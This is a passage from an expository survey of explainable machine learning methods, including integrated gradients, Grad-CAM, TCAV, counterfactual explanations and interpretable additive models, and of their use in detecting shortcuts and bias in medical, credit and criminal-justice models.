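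IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average slope along the path. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In practice, the software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at 20 to 300 points along the path.

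The shares always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same attributions, which isn't true of some earlier methods. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their axioms singled out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that each of four other sets of axioms does single it out.

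The formula can also give zero attribution to pixels that affect the output. Its first factor is the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets exactly zero. If a network recognises penguins partly by their black feathers, the blackest feathers get no attribution. A white baseline does the same to white pixels. In a photograph of a face, a black baseline gives dark skin or hair a smaller multiplier than light skin or hair, regardless of how the network uses them.

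Sundararajan and colleagues reply that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so some baseline is unavoidable. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. Black images and random noise both qualify, but they can produce different heatmaps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the choice of baseline an open question. Averaging over several baselines makes the result less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose them.

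Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes heatmaps for convolutional networks, which process an image as a stack of grids. Each grid in the last convolutional layer records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The software computes the slope of a label's score, such as the score for "nurse", with respect to every cell, and averages the slopes within each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The grids may have only 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap is coarse, but it differs between labels. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "cat" heatmap covers only the cat.

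### Wolves, horses and nurses

A few memorable cases made these methods popular. In the best known, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

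The study was small, used a deliberately bad classifier, and had no control group of students who looked at the same photographs for longer without explanations. A less famous case from the same paper is better evidence because the flaw was not planted deliberately. A classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was 94% accurate on a standard test. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, while a version trained without many of these words reached 69.0%.

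*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models that recognised horses about equally well. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model layer by layer until every pixel has a share. For one model, the heatmap highlighted a tag in the corner giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag lowered the model's horse score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

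The model that relied on the tag was of an older type, based on Fisher vectors, although people often retell this as a story about deep learning. The deep network relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. But the software had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The team missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand. They found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters, and they confirmed it by changing the padding.

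Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to find a gender bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network was 82% accurate on a test set with a more even gender balance, but it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) measured this kind of bias by counting how often the heatmap falls on the face, hair or gender-specific headwear. A model trained without the bias had the lowest count.

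In all three image cases, the heatmap pointed to a possible shortcut and other evidence confirmed it. A bright patch over a face does not show whether the network is using sex, age, skin colour or a stethoscope just below the chin. Heatmaps are also well suited to these cases because the shortcuts occupy a particular place in the picture. Defenders answer that finding a likely shortcut is still very useful. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a single explained image can be enough to expose the reliance on the tag, while ordinary accuracy tests would never do so. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want to give up on explaining black boxes to users, accept that the tools are useful for debugging. Later experiments tested how often the tools find shortcuts that researchers have planted.

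### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap may look convincing because it outlines the object a person would look at. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained network at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. In another, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A faithful heatmap should change a great deal in both cases.

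Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change when a trained network's weights are randomised, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient to give sharper pictures, changed very little when the weights in the later layers were randomised, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the object remained recognisable. They compared such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any trained model.

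Sundararajan and Taly had already answered an earlier paper with similar findings in a short 2018 note. They traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. It ignored whether each attribution was positive or negative, and it included the pixels that get zero because the baseline is black. When they corrected both, the attributions for the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. This is a good defence of the attribution values but a less convincing one of the images made from them, and they conceded that how viewers interpret the difference needed more work.

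Passing the check shows only that the heatmap depends on the model in some way. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier tried a more demanding comparison, covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rival methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Guided Grad-CAM, which scored highest, later failed another test of faithfulness. Covering patches is also an imperfect test, since a network may react to the grey square itself rather than to the loss of what was behind it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty explanation from a faulty model.

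### An impossibility theorem

Axioms have their own limits. Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), published in *PNAS*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near an input. The theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete:** the shares add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value.
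- **The method is linear:** if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs.
- **The class of possible models is moderately rich:** it contains functions flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily qualify.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or the usual form of LIME because they are not complete, but this does not show that they are better.

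The role of completeness is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose two credit models use only income, and both give a score of 0 at zero income and 60 at $30,000. In the first model, the score keeps rising above $30,000. In the second, it peaks at $29,000 and then falls. With zero income as the baseline, a complete method must credit income with 60 in both models, so an applicant who earns $30,000 cannot tell from that number whether a pay rise would help. The proof uses linearity to extend this result to models with many inputs.

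The theorem proves only that these methods *can* fail. Like the proofs by Günther and colleagues, it concerns the worst model in a large class, and most trained networks are presumably easier cases. A baseline closer to the input can also help. Comparing with an income of 29,500 instead of zero would have revealed the falling score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a pay rise would help, for example, one can raise the income and rerun the model. They found that this direct approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods. Attributions are still useful for suggesting what to test, which is roughly how the researchers in the horse case used them.

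### Disagreement between methods

Two attribution methods can satisfy reasonable axioms and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither raises the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

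Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists and compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and even whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. Practitioners had no principled way to settle these conflicts and tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

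In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) ranked the 12 inputs to a diabetes model that combines decision-tree methods. They used SHAP, LIME, and permutation importance, which shuffles one input across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, 0.15 between LIME and permutation importance, and −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance. With only 12 inputs, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the paper's abstract and introduction give different maximum correlations, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A clearer sign of disagreement is that high blood pressure ranked first by SHAP and last by permutation importance.

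Their explanation, which is also the usual defence of the methods, is that the two measure different things. High blood pressure matters in this model mainly in combination with related conditions such as high cholesterol, and its SHAP score includes its part in those combinations. Shuffling blood pressure alone barely lowers accuracy, because the model can recover much of the same information from the related inputs. Both rankings may be right, but a doctor who sees only one of them, under the heading "most important factors", cannot tell which sense of "important" applies.

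### Worse explanations for some groups

Explanations can match a model's behavior more closely for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan et al., 2022) examined methods, such as LIME, that explain a black box by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. For each protected group, the study measured fidelity, meaning how closely the simpler model reproduces the black box's predictions. The data came from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. Across two types of black box and four explanation methods, fidelity differed significantly between groups.

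High average fidelity can hide an explanation method's unreliability for a minority. A doctor using such a method would get fairly accurate explanations of the model's decisions for most patients and less accurate ones for the rest, with no indication of which were which. An auditor looking for bias against that minority would have the least accurate explanations for the cases under investigation.

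The explanation method may be only part of the cause. A group with few people in the data, or whose records differ from everyone else's, is harder for any simple model to fit, and the black box may also behave more erratically for that group. Balagopalan and colleagues trained the simpler models with techniques designed to protect the worst-served cases. This narrowed the gap in some settings but not in others, so they recommend telling users how large the remaining gap is.

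## Explaining with concepts and altered cases

Two other families of post hoc explanation can help where a heatmap is ambiguous. Concept methods measure how sensitive a network is to something people can name, such as stripes or dark skin. Counterfactual explanations give an altered version of the input that would have received a different decision.

### Testing for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known concept method, TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction across many units. To find out whether a melanoma classifier is sensitive to skin tone, an auditor with white-box access could do the following:

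1. Collect photographs of healthy dark skin and healthy light skin.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear model that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards dark skin, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take many photographs labelled "melanoma" and calculate, for each, whether the melanoma score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
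5. Report the fraction of photographs for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score.

The calculation in step 4 multiplies each unit's slope by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. Suppose the layer has two units and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with slopes of 2 and −1 gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it counts towards the score. One with slopes of 1 and −1 gives −0.2, so it doesn't. If 83 of 100 photographs count, the TCAV score is 0.83.

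The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives the maximum score of 1. Fitting also produces a direction for any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fitting, typically 500 times with different random comparison images, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the paper that introduced TCAV, reported that two widely used image networks were sensitive to a "female" concept when recognising aprons, although nobody had trained them to recognise sex. Another experiment used networks trained on pictures with captions written into them, some of them wrong, and measured how much each network relied on the captions by removing them. TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps correctly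 identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The main limitation for detecting bias is that the auditor has to name the concept first. TCAV gives a score only for concepts that someone has collected pictures of. If a classifier relies on the pink tint of a clinic's lighting, tests for skin tone, age and hair may all show no effect.

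The example pictures may also capture something other than the concept they are labelled with. If the photographs of dark skin are also dimly lit, the direction mixes skin tone with lighting. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, where they trained a classifier to detect a blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma, using labels from another model. The images with high and low veil labels differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil itself. TCAV still identified the veil as the target, because its example pictures came from the same labels. With 16 better-matched classifiers, each trained to detect one known concept, TCAV identified the right concept in 11. Part of the problem was that, in the layers they tested in two of the three network types, the slopes are the same for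 every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

Counterfactual explanations don't require anyone to name a concept or understand the network. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to give people useful reasons for automated decisions. Software searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

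λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the score the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The software raises λ until the model's score is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results.

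Suppose an invented lender computes a score of 2 × income in thousands of pounds + 4 × years in the current job, and accepts anyone who reaches 100. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and five years in the job scores 80, and would need either £10,000 more income or five more years to be accepted. Dividing each change by the typical variation, say £8,000 for income and two years for time in the job, gives distances of 10/8 = 1.25 and 5/2 = 2.5, with any mixture of the two changes falling in between. The income change is the smallest, so the explanation is "you would have been accepted with an income of £40,000". Without dividing by the typical variation, the distances would be 10 and 5, and the applicant would hear about the five years instead. Both explanations are true of the model, but a technical choice that the applicant never sees determines which one they get. Wachter and colleagues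 recommend offering several explanations.

They also showed how such an explanation can expose bias. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. For each of five students, they asked what changes would have produced an average prediction. For one Black student, the answer was both scoring 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and being White. For the three White students, only the exam score changed.

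A counterfactual that changes someone's race is good evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but a model can use race even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The explanations for the White students, for example, do not show that the same network uses race. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

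### If the applicant had been of another race

Three similar-sounding questions about race and a decision can have different answers. Suppose the refused applicant belongs to a group that employers underpay, and the lender records race but doesn't use it to calculate the score.

| Question | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? | Income rises to £40,000 | Accepted |
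| What happens if only the recorded race changes? | One entry on the form | Refused, with the same score of 80 |
| What would have happened if the applicant had been of another race? | Race and everything it affected | Depends on what race affected |

Anyone who can run the model can answer the first two questions. The emergency triage test that added the word "Black" was an example of the second. The last question is about the applicant's life as well as the model, so answering it requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe what affects what.

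Suppose the causal model is income = 38 − 10 × R + U, in thousands of pounds. R is 1 for members of the underpaid group and 0 for everyone else, and U stands for everything else that affects the applicant's income. The standard method, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. The first is to work out U from the facts, which gives 30 − 38 + 10 = 2. The second is to set R to 0 and keep U the same. The third is to recalculate, which gives an income of £40,000 and a score of 100, so the lender would have accepted the applicant.

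By this standard the lender's rule is unfair. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), call a predictor counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

for every prediction y and every alternative a′. Both sides concern one person, with features x and protected attribute a. The left side is the probability of the prediction with the person's actual attribute, and the right side is its probability if the attribute had been a′ and its effects had followed. Kusner and colleagues argue that purely statistical criteria cannot show how unfairness arises, and that explicit causal models can.

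The answer depends on the causal model, which may be wrong. Suppose another analyst thinks the underpaid group earns less because its members are younger on average. Race does not cause a person's age, so changing the applicant's race would leave their income at £30,000, and the lender's rule would pass. If the lender has no record of age, it cannot tell from its data which analyst is right. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes the same point formally, noting that fairness is defined relative to the true causal model but developers have to fit an approximation.

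Some philosophers doubt that the question has a definite answer even with perfect data. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), point out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. The choice is hard because it depends on what race is. If race is ancestry, the applicant would have needed different parents and arguably would have been someone else. But race may instead be a social position, made up partly of where people live and how employers treat them, in which case it makes little sense to change race first and then ask how those things would change.

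This is a strong objection to asking in general what would have happened to a person, but it doesn't rule out narrower questions. Researchers can send employers identical applications under different names and measure the response. This gives a usable estimate of one effect of perceived race without anyone having to reimagine the applicant's whole life.

### Altered chest X-rays

Wachter and colleagues' search works badly on images because the smallest change that alters a classifier's decision is usually a faint pattern of noise that people can barely see. Researchers therefore use image generators, networks trained to produce realistic pictures, so that the altered image differs in ways a doctor can recognise.

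In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Following the approach of recent publications, they combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

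To see what the networks could have learned, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease. It also changed the letters marking the patient's left or right side, and the brightness of the image's edges, which depends partly on how the patient was positioned.

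The generator had learned the difference between two collections of images, but the classifier did not necessarily use that difference, so the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers, and the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, enough to raise a predicted probability of one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted probability.

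Testing at another hospital is the usual way to catch shortcuts like these, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss some. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If infection rates differ between men and women at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

### What dermatologists saw in altered photographs

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later audited five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in 2023). For each classifier, they trained a generator to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would call benign and another it would call malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they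 chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

The dermatologists named the features after seeing them, which avoids TCAV's main limitation. But they still had to notice a difference and have words for it, so the audit could miss patterns that only a machine would detect.

| Difference between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
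|---|---|---|
| Darker mole or lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for three classifiers, in magnified images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Sound |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied | Debatable; may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in magnified images | Debatable; may indicate the part of the body |
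| Pinker image | Varied | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | Skin tone, lighting or both |

ModelDerm was the exception, rating darker lesions as more benign in magnified images, a type absent from its training data. The team checked one finding directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, as the earlier altered photographs had suggested. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), co-author Su-In Lee says that heatmaps are poorly suited to dermatology because the relevant features overlap and consist of textures and tones.

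Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it was most prominent for a classifier trained only on light skin. The classifiers may rate dark skin itself as more suspicious, but the audit does not establish this because the generator could not separate skin tone from lighting. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a dependence on lighting would also be worrying, because manufacturers have often tuned cameras for light skin. The audit found a possible cause of racial bias without anyone asking about race, but confirming it would require photographs in which skin tone and lighting vary separately.

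### Checking the generator

Newer generators make better images, but a realistic image may not be a faithful explanation. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of retinal images, experts judged whether the altered images looked real. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* adds a check by running altered tissue images through three independent classifiers, whose predictions moved in the intended direction. This suggests the edits did not just reflect one model's quirks, although classifiers trained on similar images can rely on the same shortcut.

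In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered images reveal a shortcut of known strength. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the fluid was increasingly correlated with the direction of the X-ray. They then used a generator to flip the direction, which changed 11% of the predictions when there was no planted correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. A standard measure of accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout and did not clearly reveal the shortcut.

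Their generator can also edit a patient's apparent sex, which would be useful for auditing sex bias. But in tests of these edits, a separate classifier gave the original answer about fluid for only 81% of the edited images. Some of the disagreement is probably the classifier's error. Still, if an edit meant to change sex also adds or removes fluid, a changed diagnosis may be correct rather than biased.

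Rahman and colleagues measured this spillover for skin images. Their generator has a separate control for each of seven features on a dermatology checklist. Increasing pigmentation raised a second model's reading of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading of the blue-white veil by 7.2. Even so, the method using the altered images identified the right concept in all 16 matched classifiers, compared with 11 for TCAV.

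They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which left nothing real to learn. One of their original rules would have identified four of these as pigmentation detectors, so they recommend comparing every result with such classifiers. The pigmentation finding held up under that comparison, as more pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers trained on real labels from two large datasets, on average about four times as strongly as in the shuffled ones. This agrees with what the dermatologists reported in the earlier audit.

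## Models simple enough to read

Attributions, concept tests and counterfactuals describe a black box after training. The alternative is to train a white-box model, which needs no separate explanation. People built such models by hand long before machine learning. Burgess's 1928 score for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the score could see the prejudice, and this is the main attraction of readable models for finding bias.

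### Rules and points

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that stops at the first one that applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
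2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but theorems let the software skip most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

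A judge could memorise this model. A defendant can see at once that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. To check a deep network for the same difference, an auditor would have to think of that comparison and run it.

Scoring systems work similarly, adding and subtracting a few whole-number points. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. Algorithms can now choose the items and points, and researchers used one such algorithm to help build a World Health Organization screening scale for adult attention deficit disorder.

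### Sums of curves

A points score jumps at its cut-offs, such as a 40th birthday. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each f is a curve, learned in training, that gives one input's contribution to the score. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

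In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If nothing else changes the score, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of −0.85 and a 30% risk. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27 and the risk is 19%.

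The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It builds each curve by adding up many small decision trees that use only that input. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, each shown as a coloured grid. An input's share is the height of its curve at the patient's value, so working it out doesn't require a method like SHAP. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations of single predictions are therefore exact.

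### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

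A less accurate system that learned rules produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death in pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the rule to send these patients home would have deprived them of the care that kept them alive.

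The researchers found this in the rules and inferred that the neural network must have learned the same thing from the same data, though people often retell it as something found inside the network. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else of this kind it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment. The project chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

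Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets, using 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can repair the model by deleting that term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves.

The curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, so the team checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, someone had coded all normal rates as zero.

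Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
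| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive models.

A test like this cannot show that the asthma term is dangerous. People with asthma died less often in the test data too, so a model scores better if it keeps the term. The right value for the term has to come from medical knowledge, because the data include few asthma patients who went without the extra care.

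The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so it is readable only in a loose sense. In Lipton's vocabulary, it is decomposable but far from simulatable. Caruana and colleagues therefore showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk, but a reader who sees only those six could easily miss a proxy further down the list.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin makes the best-known case for using readable models instead of explaining black boxes:

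1. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, it could replace it.
2. A readable model's explanation is exactly what the model computes.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, it is possible to train a readable model that is about as accurate as a black box.
4. So nobody should use a black box for such a decision when an equally accurate readable model exists.

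The first premise, which Afroogh and colleagues share, is convincing for stand-in models such as LIME's. If a stand-in agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell. The premise does not rule out exact counterfactuals, but Rudin objects that these still don't help people combine a score with facts outside the database. For example, a judge who could see how a risk score was calculated would notice that it left out the seriousness of the current crime. The judge would not learn this from a statement that one fewer prior arrest would have changed the result.

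Rudin gives a general reason for the third premise. When data are limited, many different models are about equally accurate, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory of why readable models often do well, not as a guarantee that one exists for any given task.

Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, because doing so exposed errors in the data and false assumptions.

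*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the conclusion more strictly, requiring anyone who deploys a black box to first prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. This standard is very demanding, because nobody can try every readable model. Rudin's paper also proposes a milder rule, which would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This rule is much easier to defend, because it would be useful even if the third premise were often false.

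### COMPAS and the three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the reoffending score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. On the Broward County data, the three-rule list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. People enter many of these by hand, and if each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than readable models did, which suggests that the rule list doesn't match COMPAS merely because COMPAS is a poor tool.

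COMPAS was designed by experts without machine learning, and it is a black box because its maker keeps it secret. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), its documentation describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities: current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for violence, non-compliance, and work and education. The score would be readable if the company published the weights and how it calculates each subscale. The company has little reason to do so. Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

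The secrecy has made claims of racial bias hard to settle. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than comparable defendants. It assumed that the score falls with age in a straight line, as the documentation implies. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of people with no known criminal history and found that each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. A straight line therefore misestimates the effect of age, and if racial groups differ in age, that error can look like an effect of race.

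This undermines ProPublica's evidence that COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased. Rudin and colleagues lacked many of the questionnaire answers, including one on how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which could act as a proxy for race. They also found that a model using only age, which is about as easy to read as a model can be, is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

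### Accuracy on tables

Predicting reoffending may favour readable models, since much of what leads to an arrest is not in any database. Readable models have also done well in credit scoring. In 2018, the company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

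Wider comparisons with older black-box models also find similar performance. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had an average AUC of 0.9188 on 40 datasets, just ahead of two leading kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). But the lead came from the 16 datasets that were artificial. On the other 24, the published averages imply a virtual tie at about 0.91.

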